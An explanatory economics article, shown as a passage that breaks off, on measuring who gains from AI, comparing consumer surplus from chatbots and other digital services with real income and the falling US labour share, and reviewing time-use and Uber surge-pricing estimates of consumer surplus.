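# Measuring who gains from AI: consumer surplus compared with income

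## What consumer surplus, real income and the labour share each measure

People can gain from artificial intelligence (AI) as earners and as users. Earners may get higher pay, or profits if they own part of a company that builds or uses AI. Government statisticians record most of that money in the national accounts, which track what a country produces and who receives the income. Users may get help from a chatbot with a letter or a tax form. Most of them pay little or nothing for it, so hardly any of this gain appears in the accounts. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its user, in money, and what the user pays for it.

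The two kinds of gain need not go to the same people. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two extremes as alternative futures in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026). In one, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity that everyone can use. In the other, a few firms dominate and the returns go mainly to their owners. But parts of both could happen at once, with free chatbots for everybody and a growing share of national income for the owners of data centres. The question behind most of the research on the subject is whether workers are worse off if AI lowers their share of income but gives everyone cheap or free services.

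Measuring who gains from AI requires real income and the labour share as well as consumer surplus. Real income is money income adjusted for price changes. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The three measures partly overlap, and many errors in arguments about who gains from AI occur there.

### Consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the area under a product's demand curve and above its price. The demand curve arranges people's reservation prices from highest to lowest. A reservation price is the price at which a person would just stop buying or using the product. If a student would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot, a shopkeeper up to $10 and a pensioner up to $2, the chatbot has one user at a price of $20, two at $5 and three at $1. When the chatbot is free, consumer surplus is the whole area under the curve, $30 + $10 + $2, or $42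 a month.

If the company starts charging $5, the pensioner stops using the chatbot. The student still gets $25 more than she pays and the shopkeeper $5 more, so consumer surplus falls by $12 to $30. The company collects $10 of that $12, and nobody collects the other $2, which is the value the pensioner no longer gets. Consumer spending on the chatbot rises from nothing to $10 in the national accounts, even though all three people are worse off.

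The accounts have a different purpose, so this is not a flaw in them. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces, mostly at market prices. Avinash Collis, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who has produced several of the best-known estimates for digital services, stresses that statisticians never meant GDP to measure welfare. The two often rise together, but Collis points out in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that the link breaks down for digital goods that cost nothing to copy and that companies give away. A blog post, *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), quotes Collis, Erik Brynjolfsson and their co-authors on a related problem, which is that a new good has no price before it appears, so statisticians have nothing to compare its first price with. For the student, the chatbot's arrival was like a price cut from $30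 to zero, which no price collector could have observed.

### Two questions about the same chatbot

The student answered $30, but she might give another number if the question were different. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get a good. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give up a good they already have. The two generally differ, although standard theory says they should nearly agree for a good that takes up a tiny part of someone's budget.

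Write V(m, 1) for the wellbeing of a person who has monthly income m and the chatbot, and V(m, 0) for the same person without the chatbot. For someone whose income is y, the definitions become:

V(y − WTP, 1) = V(y, 0)

V(y + WTA, 0) = V(y, 1)

In the top line, a person gets the chatbot and then pays money until she is as well off as she was before it came. Economists call that sum the compensating variation of the chatbot's arrival. In the bottom line, she never gets the chatbot, and someone gives her money until she is as well off as the chatbot would have made her. That sum is the equivalent variation. (When an interviewer asks a current user to give up the service, the change is a loss, and textbooks swap the two labels, but the sums stay the same.) So WTP uses her well-being without the good as the baseline, and WTA uses her well-being with it.

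Income limits what a person would pay for a good (willingness to pay, or WTP) but not what they would need to be paid to give it up (willingness to accept, or WTA). If a service makes each dollar go a quarter further for a woman with $3,000 a month, she would pay at most $600 a month for it, because $2,400 with the service is as good as $3,000 without it. She would want $750 a month to give it up. If the service instead made each dollar go ten times as far, her WTP would rise to $2,700 and her WTA to $27,000. Leaving aside borrowing and savings, her WTP can never exceed $3,000, while her WTA has no limit for a good that no amount of money could replace. In practice, the gap between WTP and WTA can be wide even for something as ordinary as Facebook, where income can't be the whole explanation.

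WTP is the right measure for the question about workers. Suppose AI cuts a worker's pay by L dollars a month and gives her a free chatbot. She is worse off if V(y − L, 1) is lower than V(y, 0), which by the top equation happens exactly when L is greater than her WTP. The largest pay cut the chatbot can offset is therefore her WTP, and a WTA figure will usually overstate it, by a little or by a great deal. WTA is the right measure for other questions, such as how much a ban on chatbots would harm people who already rely on them. But Collis's estimate of $97 billion in annual surplus for American users in 2024 comes from a WTA question.

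### What the labour share counts

The labour share is one sum of money divided by another, and its level depends on whose income counts as labour income and on the choice of denominator. Estimates for the United States are near 50% in some sources and near 60% in others.

*Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by the economists DiSalvo and York of the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, shows why. It breaks down gross domestic income, the total of all incomes that production generates, which was about $32.2 trillion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026.

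| Where a dollar of US gross domestic income went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Employees' wages and salaries | 41.5 |
| Employees' benefits | 8.9 |
| Profits after corporate tax, interest and rents | nearly 17 |
| Income of proprietorships and partnerships | 6.7 |
| Depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

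Employees' pay alone comes to 50.4 cents of each dollar of gross domestic income, which is the source of the labour share figures near 50%. It leaves out the earnings of self-employed people such as plumbers, dentists and shop owners. Counting all 6.7 cents of business owners' income as pay for labour raises the share to 57.1%, but this overstates it, because part of what a shop owner takes home is a return on the shop. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, tries to add only the part that pays for the owner's labour, and it divides by GDP, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). GDP and gross domestic income are equal in principle, since one person's spending is another's income, but statisticians estimate them from different records, so a small gap remains.

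Nobody observes how a shop owner's income splits between work and ownership, so statisticians have to assume a split. The best-known American series on the labour share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and the bureau's *Estimating the US labor share* explains the method. The BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. If employees average $45 an hour and a plumber works 160 hours in a month, the BLS credits him with $7,200 of labour income, whatever he took home. If he made $10,000, the other $2,800 counts as a return on his van and tools. If he made $6,000, the method implies that his van and tools lost him $1,200. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, it implied that the self-employed as a group earned a negative return on their capital.

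The way self-employed people's income is split between labour and capital affects the trend in the labour share as well as its level. DiSalvo and York estimate that the BLS method assigned less than a fifth of business owners' income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today. An OECD paper, *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, used a finer assumption. It credited each self-employed American with the average earnings of employees of the same sex, age group, industry and education, which raised the labour share by 2.5 percentage points.

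The BLS series also leaves out government, non-profit institutions, private households and farms, so it covers about three quarters of the economy. Its denominator is gross output, before depreciation is deducted. If depreciation and taxes are deducted, as DiSalvo and York prefer, employees' pay is 68.3% of what remains. They say it is misleading to speak of a record low, because the same measure stood at about 69% in the late 1940s. Their figures are a fair correction to the idea that capital takes half of everything, but they also show that employees' share has fallen from about 75% in the 1970s, and that the share of profits, interest and rents has risen from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%.

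The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests measuring the labour share against net output to see how far workers share in what the country can consume, and against gross output to see whether pay keeps up with productivity. The net figure is more relevant to whether workers are worse off, but most headlines use gross figures.

### The latest figures, and causes older than AI

Employees' pay was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The official labour share, which includes the self-employed, was 52.7% in the same quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is down from 55.3% at the beginning of 2025 and is the lowest since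 the series began in 1947.

Economists long thought the labour share hardly moved. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1939 that its stability was among the "best-established" facts in economic statistics. On the BLS series, it fell by only about two points between 1947 and the turn of the century, then dropped faster. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts it at 63.9% in early 2000. It dipped below 60% for the first time in 2005 and reached 56.0% at the end of 2011, before partially recovering. That decline came more than a decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A survey by the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, whose abstract appears in Jayakumar's post *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026), found that the US labour share in 2022 was already the lowest since the Great Depression.

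Economists have several explanations for the earlier fall, and the BLS article reviews the main ones. Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman studied more than 50 countries and argued that investment goods, especially computers, became so cheap that firms used more capital and relatively less labour. They attributed about half of the decline to this. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin pointed to the offshoring of the most labour-intensive parts of production to countries with lower wages. They also attributed about a third of the American decline to the BLS assumption about the self-employed, so that part may be an artefact of measurement. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) adds the weakening of private-sector unions, and reports that a return to the labour share of 1980 would mean about $2 trillion more in pay each year, or $12,000 for each employed American.

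Whether AI contributed to the latest drop in the labour share is in dispute. S&P Global (2026) reports the view that technological change, particularly AI, has been a leading contributor since the pandemic, because companies are investing heavily in data centres whose returns go to shareholders. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, disagrees. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, that the productivity gains behind the squeeze largely predate the AI boom and came from ordinary automation, tighter cost control and capital spending. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published in the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, reaches a compatible result. It finds that the payroll share fell between 2019 and 2024 because of changes within industries rather than shifts of activity between them, as in the two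 previous downturns, and sees little that sets the post-pandemic path apart from earlier cycles.

Higher tariffs also lower the labour share mechanically, because customs duties are part of the price of output but not of anyone's wage. After correcting for this, the forecaster Joel Prakken finds no decline in the labour share since ChatGPT appeared. Even without his correction, AI can't have caused much of the long decline. On the BLS series, the share fell more than eight points between 2000 and the start of 2025, before businesses used AI heavily, and about two and a half points since. Some of the later fall also coincides with the new tariffs.

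Workers' total pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If the share goes from 55% to 52% while output grows by 8%, total pay still rises by about 2%. Whether that pay buys more depends on prices.

### Real income and the price index

Statisticians compute real income by dividing money income by a price index. To build the index, they choose a basket of goods that matches what households buy, set its price in a base year to 100, and price the same basket again later. If a household's basket costs $3,000 a month in the base year and $3,090 a year later, the index rises to 103. A monthly wage that rose from $3,000 to $3,150 over that year is then worth $3,150 ÷ 1.03, or about $3,058, in base-year prices. Money pay has risen by 5%, but real pay has risen by only 1.9%.

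Hourly pay in the nonfarm business sector rose by 4.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Consumer prices rose by roughly 3.5%, so real hourly pay rose by 0.7%, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. An hour of work therefore bought slightly more than a year earlier, even though the labour share hit its record low that quarter. Whether this leaves workers better or worse off depends partly on the comparison. They are a little better off than a year earlier, but worse off than they would be if their pay had kept pace with output.

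The labour share needs no price index because both halves of the fraction are in current dollars, so cheaper goods can raise real pay without changing the labour share. Statisticians adjust pay using the prices consumers face, and output using the prices of everything businesses produce, including machines. These prices can change at different rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that this difference accounted for virtually all of the gap between growth in productivity and growth in real hourly pay from the early 1970s to about 2000. If AI mainly makes business equipment and business services cheaper, workers will benefit only to the extent that firms pass the savings on in consumer prices.

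### Three groups of gains, and how to count them once

Consumers' gains from AI fall into three groups. Some are price falls that the price index already records, some are quality improvements that it may miss, and the rest come from free services, which it leaves out.

Double counting happens when the price index records a fall in prices, because the same gain appears in both real income and consumer surplus. Suppose a worker earns and spends $3,000 a month, including $100 on five language lessons at $20 each. If AI makes lessons cheaper to provide and their price drops to $8, her old basket costs $2,940, the index falls by 2%, and her real wage rises by about $60 a month. Her consumer surplus on those five lessons also rises by $60, because she pays $12 less for each. These are the same $60, so an economist who adds the two credits her with $120.

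A fixed-basket index misses a small part of her gain. At $8 a lesson she buys eight a month instead of five, and the three extra lessons are worth more to her than their price. If her demand curve is a straight line between the two points, the difference is half of 3 × $12, or $18. It is fair to add this $18, but not the full $78.

The same mistake is easy to make with William Nordhaus's widely quoted estimate that consumers received about 97% of the gains from new technology in the twentieth century and firms 3%. Collis cites it as a reason to measure consumer welfare directly. But Nordhaus worked from official productivity and profit statistics, so the consumers' 97% is largely price falls that the price indexes captured. The century's growth in real wages already includes these gains, so adding them to it would count them twice.

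Quality improvements are harder to account for. If a $20 subscription buys a much better model this year than last, the price collector may write down $20 both times and record no change. For some products, including phones, statisticians try to correct for this by estimating what the new features are worth and treating that part of the price as payment for a better product. They can't do this for everything, and the gains they miss may be large. Collis estimates that improvements to smartphones, such as better cameras, add 0.63 percentage points to growth a year, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 points for Facebook. It is unclear how reliable the smartphone estimate is, since the valuations of phone cameras came from a laboratory experiment with students in the Netherlands, as *Accounting for free goods in GDP* explains. Surplus from quality should be added to real wages only to the extent that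 statisticians have missed it, and usually nobody knows exactly how much they have missed.

A free chatbot takes up no part of anyone's spending, so it has no weight in the price basket and no effect on measured real wages. Suppose the language student gives up her lessons and practises with a free chatbot that suits her just as well. No price in the basket has changed, so her measured real wage is the same, yet she has $100 a month to spend on something else. Her consumer surplus is therefore a gain that real wages don't already include. The statistics record the $100 of income her former teacher has lost but not her gain, which is the best reason for measuring consumer surplus.

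Even then, a second overlap can arise through work. Barr described an experiment in which professionals finished writing tasks 40% faster with AI. A freelance translator with the same advantage earns more in a month, and statisticians count the extra money as income. If an interviewer asks how much money she would accept to give up the chatbot, she will naturally include those earnings in her answer. Part of her "surplus" is then pay that the national accounts already contain, and an interviewer who asks only about the chatbot as a whole cannot separate that pay from what the chatbot is worth to her at home.

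## Valuing the internet and ChatGPT by the time people spend on them

Economists can estimate the value of a free service from the time people spend on it. Even when a website is free, its users give up time they could have spent earning money or doing something else. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow developed this idea into a method and applied it to the internet in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006). At the time, Americans spent about 0.2% of their consumer budgets on internet access but about 10% of their leisure time online, so their spending was a poor measure of how much they benefited.

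### How a wage becomes a price

Goolsbee and Klenow used the wage as the price of time. Take a woman who earns $20 an hour and is awake for 112 hours a week. If she worked all of those hours she would earn $2,240, which is her full income. In practice she takes part of it as pay and the rest as hours off, worth $20 each. Eight hours a week online therefore cost her $160 in pay she could have earned, many times the price of the connection. Her weekly budget is

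PC + F + WT + WL = W

Here W is her full income, C is the goods she buys, P is their price and F is the flat fee for internet access. T is the share of her waking time she spends online, and L is the share she spends on other leisure.

To get from this budget to consumer surplus, Goolsbee and Klenow needed a demand curve. They had to know how much less time people would spend online if an hour cost more. Nobody sets the price of an hour, but wages differ between people, so an hour online costs a lawyer more than it costs a cashier. An hour of any other leisure costs the lawyer more too. But most other leisure also takes money. An evening at the cinema costs a ticket as well as the evening, and a higher wage raises only the cost of the evening. So as wages rise, time online becomes more expensive relative to other pastimes, and the better paid should spend less of their leisure on it:

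ln(T / L) = constant − α(σ − 1) ln W

In this equation, α is the share of money, as opposed to time, in the cost of everything other than the internet. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people swap time online for other things. Goolsbee and Klenow took the hours people spent online for personal reasons from a survey of American households, measured how fast those hours fell as wages rose, and solved for σ.

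The surplus follows from σ and T. If the demand curve is a straight line, the surplus is a triangle, and the gain as a share of full income is roughly

T / (2σ(1 − T))

If σ instead stays the same all the way down to the first minute online, the gain is

(1 − T)^(−1/(σ − 1)) − 1

For someone who spends 7% of her waking time online, with a σ of 1.3, the straight line puts the gain at 2.9% of full income and the curve with constant σ puts it at 27%. *The Attention Economy*, a 2012 paper by Brynjolfsson and Oh that extended the method, puts Goolsbee and Klenow's own results at around 3% with a straight line and as high as 25% with constant σ. Goolsbee and Klenow preferred the more cautious estimate of 2% to 3% of full income, or several thousand dollars a year for each user. For the woman on $20 an hour, 2.9% is about $3,400 a year.

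The ninefold difference comes from the value assigned to the first few minutes online. With a constant σ, the value of a minute rises without limit as time online approaches zero, so a person would give up a great deal to keep those minutes. Hardly any subscriber spends so little time online, so no data can show what those minutes are worth.

σ is also hard to estimate accurately. If money makes up 40% of the cost of other pastimes, doubling someone's wage lowers their time online relative to other leisure by about 8% when σ is 1.3 and about 15% when it is 1.6. That small difference in behaviour cuts the constant-σ gain from 27% to 13%, though it cuts the straight-line gain only from 2.9% to 2.4%. Better-paid people may also like the internet more for reasons unrelated to the price of their time, such as their schooling. They would then spend more time online than their wages alone would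 predict, making the estimate of σ too low and the gain too high. The basic pattern does hold up, though. Brynjolfsson and Oh cite work by Avi Goldfarb and Jeff Prince, who found that richer Americans were more likely to get the internet but that, among those who had it, poorer people spent more time on it.

These gains are measured as willingness to accept (WTA). On the constant-σ curve, willingness to pay (WTP) is 21% of full income, compared with a WTA of 27%. On the straight line, the two are nearly equal.

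### Whose hours count for more

Valuing time at the wage affects who appears to gain. An hour of free video counts for more dollars for a lawyer on $100 an hour than for a cashier on $15, even if they enjoy it equally, so adding up dollars puts most of the surplus with the well paid. As a share of full income, their gains are the same if they spend the same share of their time online. If AI cut the cashier's wage by a tenth, the estimated dollar value of her free services would also fall by about a tenth, even though the services had not changed.

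Wages are an unreliable measure of what time is worth to people without paid work. A retired or unemployed person who spends an hour online gives up another pastime rather than pay, and nobody observes what that pastime is worth. An economist could use the wage of similar people in work, but someone who has looked for a job for six months evidently can't get that wage. Even employees on fixed shifts often can't work an extra hour for pay. People out of work also have the most free time, so wages are least reliable for the group with the most hours to value.

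### Television, better websites and unstable totals

Brynjolfsson and Oh changed the model in three ways. They added television as a separate pastime, because people swap the internet for television more readily than for food or clothes. They capped the value of the first minute online, which removes the infinite value in the constant-σ curve. And they allowed the internet to improve, measuring its quality by the number of active websites, so that they could estimate how much the gain grew each year.

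Brynjolfsson and Oh estimated that the internet's total value to Americans averaged $838 billion a year between 2007 and 2011, or 5.8% of GDP, and grew by an average of $159 billion a year. They credited free sites with two thirds of that growth, $106 billion a year, because people spent about two thirds of their online time on them. The same calculation based only on what people paid for access gave $4.2 billion.

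These totals change much more than the hours people spend online or watching television. Americans' leisure time online rose by 21% over the period, from 4.75 to 5.75 hours a week, while its estimated value more than doubled, from $562 billion to $1,196 billion. In 2009 people spent 10% more time online than the year before, yet the estimated value fell by $42 billion. Television's value dropped by more than $300 billion in each of 2008 and 2009 and then recovered almost all of it in 2010, though viewing stayed between 18 and 20 hours a week throughout. Brynjolfsson and Oh chose six parameters to fit ten yearly figures for time online. A model with that much freedom will fit closely, so their close fit is weak evidence that the parameters are right. In the later journal version, also called *The Attention Economy*, the growth in value between 2002 and 2011 is about $38 billion a year, or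 0.29% of GDP. That is less than a quarter of the figure published in 2012, though the earlier starting date may explain some of the difference.

Time spent is an even worse guide to the value of a tool meant to save time. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT took up 0.40% of Americans' browsing time on home computers, which is less than two and a half minutes a week for someone who browses ten hours a week. With a σ of 1.3 and a wage of $20, the straight-line formula gives those minutes a value of about $16 a year. Counting only the 16% of households that had ever opened ChatGPT raises the value to about $100 each. Neither figure includes the time ChatGPT saves, such as an hour a user would otherwise have spent comparing washing machines. Search engines raise the same problem, so Hal Varian valued the time that Google's search engine saved its users, at up to $120 billion a year.

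### ChatGPT and the rest of the evening

Researchers can instead look at what people do with the rest of their time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) does this with records from Comscore, a company that measures website audiences. Households let Comscore log every site they visit on their home computers in return for free software or other rewards. The records cover more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, so they show the same households before and after ChatGPT's release.

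Blank and colleagues used a language model to sort 160,000 websites into productive, leisure and mixed use. Productive sites include those for education, shopping, job search and health information. Facebook and Twitch count as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. Google counts as productive and makes up a quarter of all productive time, although many people also use it for leisure, such as looking up film stars or football scores.

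Simply comparing households that took up ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading, because something other than ChatGPT may have changed their browsing. Someone who loses her job, for example, may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that makes a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT but should not otherwise affect how its browsing changes. Their instrument was the share of a household's 2021 browsing that went to sites whose main activities ChatGPT can largely perform, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. They compared households' browsing in 2024 with their browsing in 2022, controlling for income, age, region and the broad types of site they had visited.

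Households with one standard deviation more of this exposure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing had grown by about 4% more. If ChatGPT accounts for the whole 4%, all of that growth must have come from the extra 2.5 households in every hundred. Their leisure browsing rose by an estimated 150 log points, which means that it multiplied by about 4.5. Productive browsing, including time on ChatGPT itself, rose by only about 1%.

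The size of that effect is hard to believe, and the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 10% to an eighteenfold increase. Describing productive time as "unchanged" is just as imprecise, because its interval runs from a fall of more than 60% to nearly a tripling. In their November draft, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025) wrote that adopting ChatGPT *reduced* households' productive activities. The estimates without the instrument, however, show no shift towards leisure. Households that adopted ChatGPT increased their leisure browsing by 48% and their productive browsing by 71%, relative to those that didn't.

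The estimate therefore depends on the instrument, which would mislead if exposed households had another reason to browse more for fun in 2024. Many of the most exposed sites are for schoolwork, and 2021 was a year of remote lessons. A household with a teenager using Quizlet that year may have had a young adult with free evenings by 2024. Because the calculation divides by 2.5 percentage points, it multiplies any such difference by forty. Blank and colleagues checked whether exposed households were already on a different path in the year before ChatGPT's release and found no sign of it. They also found that the change in leisure came mostly in 2024, when adoption picked up. Both results support the estimate, but neither rules out a change in children's lives at the same time.

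The evidence on what people use ChatGPT for is stronger, because it doesn't rely on the instrument. Blank and colleagues looked at the half-hour periods in which someone opened ChatGPT. Productive sites took up 80% of the browsing time in those periods, and leisure sites took up less than 8%. The productive share was 25 percentage points higher than among similar people who browsed at the same time of day but never used ChatGPT. Google, school platforms, the design tool Canva and job boards stood out.

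### Turning minutes into productivity

Browsing records show how long a task took but not how much got done, so Blank and colleagues needed a model to estimate output from time. Suppose a household has five forms to fill in each month and doesn't need to fill in any more. If ChatGPT halves the time each form takes, the household spends less time on forms and more on other things. Economists call such a task a time necessity. If the household instead took on much more work because it was quicker, its productive time could rise.

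To find out which kind productive browsing is, Blank and colleagues compared rainy and dry quarters, since people browse more when it rains. When total browsing rose by 10%, productive browsing rose by about 9.3% and leisure browsing by about 13.7%. Productive time therefore grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure time when nothing else changes. After adoption, leisure rose by 151 log points, so productive time should have risen by about 102. It rose by 1, and the model attributes the missing 101 to greater efficiency:

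(1 − η) ln(1 + δ) = 0.68 × 1.51 − 0.01 ≈ 1.01

Here δ is the gain in efficiency, and η is lower the faster people tire of getting more done. Blank and colleagues report an increase of between 76% and about 176%. The higher figure corresponds to 1.01 on this scale. The lower one applies if ChatGPT also improves leisure sites, by half as much as productive ones.

These percentages are easy to misread because they measure the whole left side of the equation, not δ. Blank and colleagues call them "scaled" gains in the detailed results, but in the introduction they write that ChatGPT roughly doubles the efficiency of productive tasks. Under their preferred assumptions η is about 0.84, so finding δ means dividing by 0.16 before converting back from logs. The implied gain is about 32-fold at the bottom of the range and more than 500-fold at the top. Blank and colleagues give the example of a leaking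 tap, where ChatGPT might replace half an hour of plumbing forums with two minutes of reading. But a 32-fold gain averaged over *all* productive browsing would cut two hours of it to less than four minutes. Their comparison with workplace experiments, where the gains were about 25% to 56%, also compares different quantities.

The scaled figure is also sensitive to the average of η across activities, which Blank and colleagues had to take from earlier research on leisure. They chose 0.9. At 1.0, and if leisure sites gain anything from ChatGPT, the result falls to between 24% and 34%. At 1.07, it is below 2%.

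The idea that ChatGPT freed up time has a simpler problem. If productive time online stayed the same, ChatGPT freed no minutes there. Meanwhile, total browsing grew to about 3.5 times its earlier level. The time for the extra leisure must have come from activities that Comscore doesn't record, such as sleep, television, phone use or paid work.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea. Those who had used generative AI in the past week estimated that it cut their working time by 3.8%, but the correlation between time saved and extra output was almost zero (0.008). Suh and Oh concluded that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job. This leisure benefits workers without appearing in wages or productivity figures, but it lasts only as long as employers don't fill the time with more work. The time saving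 is also far smaller than any that Blank and colleagues report for the home, partly because Suh and Oh measured it against the entire working week.

### Who had taken up ChatGPT by the end of 2024

Comscore's records are more reliable on who uses ChatGPT than on what it does for them, since counting users requires no model.

| Share of households that had used ChatGPT on a home computer | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
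|---|---|---|
| All households | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Middle income | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Young head of household | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Middle-aged head of household | 11.3% | 21.0% |
| Older head of household | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues call this a widening "generative AI divide". The gap between high-income and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, but low-income households were adopting faster relative to where they started. High-income households were 1.7 times as likely to have used ChatGPT in late 2023 and 1.5 times as likely a year later. The age gap is larger and did not narrow in relative terms. It grew from 7.8 to 13.5 points, and households with a young head remained a little over twice as likely to have used ChatGPT. Gaps in percentage points usually widen while a new technology is spreading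 fast and close once most people have it, so we can't tell from a single year of growth whether this one will last. In an article from Stanford (2026), Blank stresses that the benefits are not spread equally by income or age.

Differences in browsing habits before ChatGPT explain little of the gap in adoption between richer and poorer households. In 2021, low-income households spent 10.0% of their browsing time on the sites most exposed to ChatGPT, and high-income households spent 11.2%. Poorer households seem to have had almost as much use for ChatGPT but adopted it less.

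But the records leave out phones. A Pew survey in February 2024 found that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the share of households in Comscore's data at the time. Pew also included use at work, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a good deal of use clearly happened outside Comscore's records. If poorer households rely more on phones, the true income gap is smaller than the table suggests. Leaving out phones also makes the leisure result less reliable, because a household that switches from watching evening videos on a phone to watching them on a laptop appears to have gained leisure even if it hasn't. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Blank and colleagues discourage readers from drawing conclusions about how people spend their unpaid hours overall.

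When Blank and colleagues split the sample by income, the share of browsing that went to leisure rose in all three groups, by between 26 and 41 percentage points. These increases are very large, but they give no clear sign that one group gained more than another. The rise in total leisure browsing was statistically significant only for low-income households, which would mean that the poorest adopters benefited most. But that estimate is a 93-fold increase, enough to take a household from ten minutes a day on leisure sites to more than 15 hours, so the share of browsing is a steadier measure.

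Even if extra leisure is measured reliably, it counts as a gain only if the people who have it value it. Economists generally assume that leisure has value in itself, as the Stanford research institute SIEPR notes in its summary of the study, and that people wouldn't choose it otherwise. Games grew most clearly of the leisure categories after adoption, and their share of browsing rose by about ten percentage points. Some of those hours were surely welcome. But experiments that paid people to stay off Facebook suggest that people sometimes spend more time online than they would like, and an hour of games that replaced an hour of sleep may not be a gain.

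## Ride-hailing and paid services: estimating surplus from prices people faced

How people respond to a price change is better evidence of their surplus than the hours they spend using a service. But prices usually change for reasons that also affect demand. Taxis cost more on New Year's Eve because more people want one, so a full taxi at a high fare doesn't show how many passengers the fare put off. *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by using records from the ride-hailing company Uber.

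### Two riders on either side of a rounding rule

When riders outnumber drivers, Uber multiplies its normal fare by a "surge" factor. In 2015 its software calculated the factor to many decimal places, but the app rounded it before showing riders a price. A factor of 1.249 became 1.2, and 1.251 became 1.3. Riders just above 1.25 therefore faced fares 8.3% higher than riders just below it, in nearly identical conditions. Uber also recorded everyone who opened the app, saw the price and left, so Cohen and colleagues could see who turned each price down.

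At the 1.25 step, the share of people who ordered a ride fell by about 3%. Dividing that by the 8.3% price increase gives a price elasticity of about −0.36, meaning that a 1% higher fare reduces rides by about 0.36%. Because fewer people ordered, the expected wait at these steps was also about eight seconds shorter, which would hide some of the effect of the price. Cohen and colleagues corrected for this. The app also rounds waiting times to whole minutes, which let them measure how much riders dislike waiting.

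They repeated the comparison at each price step up to a factor of about five. Their data covered about 48 million searches for UberX, Uber's low-cost service, in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco during the first 24 weeks of 2015. Most elasticities were between −0.4 and −0.6, and the overall figure was −0.55. Riders in Los Angeles were the least sensitive to price, at −0.33.

### From elasticities to dollars

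Rides at the normal fare cost $13.30 on average. The elasticities imply that riders would still have taken 104 million of these rides at 1.2 times the fare. Each of those rides was therefore worth at least $2.66 more than the rider paid, or $277 million in total. Riders would have taken slightly fewer rides at 1.3 times the fare, and each of those adds another $1.33. Cohen and colleagues summed these increments up to 4.9 times the fare. They then did the same for people who had paid 1.2 times the fare, 1.3 times and so on, counting only the value above what each had paid.

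Consumer surplus from UberX in the four cities totaled $2.88 billion in 2015, with a standard error of $122 million, or $1.57 for every dollar spent on rides at the normal fare. These cities accounted for 42.6% of UberX bookings in the United States, so if riders elsewhere gained as much per dollar, the national total was $6.76 billion. Riders' surplus was about twice what drivers received and six times what Uber kept.

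### What makes this stronger than a survey, and where it is weak

Uber's riders were spending their own money and didn't know anyone would study their choices, so the results are free of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do when the offer is real. The results are also based on willingness to pay (WTP), the right measure for comparing a service with lost wages.

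Cohen and colleagues tested the objection that people who see high fares may have worse alternatives, for instance because of heavy rain. Among riders shown the same rounded fare, those facing tighter conditions ordered only slightly more often, which implies that the surplus estimate is 3% to 4% too high. Giving more weight to high-fare searches that resembled ordinary ones in place, time and type of rider raised the estimate by 10.4%.

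Evidence is sparse at the top of the demand curve because only about one search in 700 showed a surge factor of four or more. Cohen and colleagues had no estimates beyond 4.9, so they assumed that nobody would pay more than that, which is surely too strict for someone about to miss a flight. If the elasticity at the highest fares continued beyond that point, the surplus would be 34% larger. This uncertainty is modest compared with the ninefold gap between the two demand curves for time online, because Uber's data extend much further up the curve.

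A more serious limitation is that a surge is brief, and other ways to travel stay the same while it lasts. The study estimates that riders would lose about $18 million if Uber's app failed for a day. If Uber closed for good, the yearly loss would probably be less than 365 times that, because riders would find substitutes and competitors would move in. If a government banned ride-hailing altogether, riders could lose more, because the estimate assumes that competing services are still there. Marginal Revolution's *What is the social value of Uber?* (2016) points out that the estimate also omits option value, since people may value knowing that they could get a ride home even on evenings when they don't need one. Two of the study's five economists, Peter Cohen and Jonathan Hall, worked at Uber.

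### Free chatbots and the $20 subscription

The method used to estimate consumer surplus from Uber rides needs a price that changes while everything else stays the same. The price of a free chatbot is always zero, so its users reveal only that they value it at more than zero.

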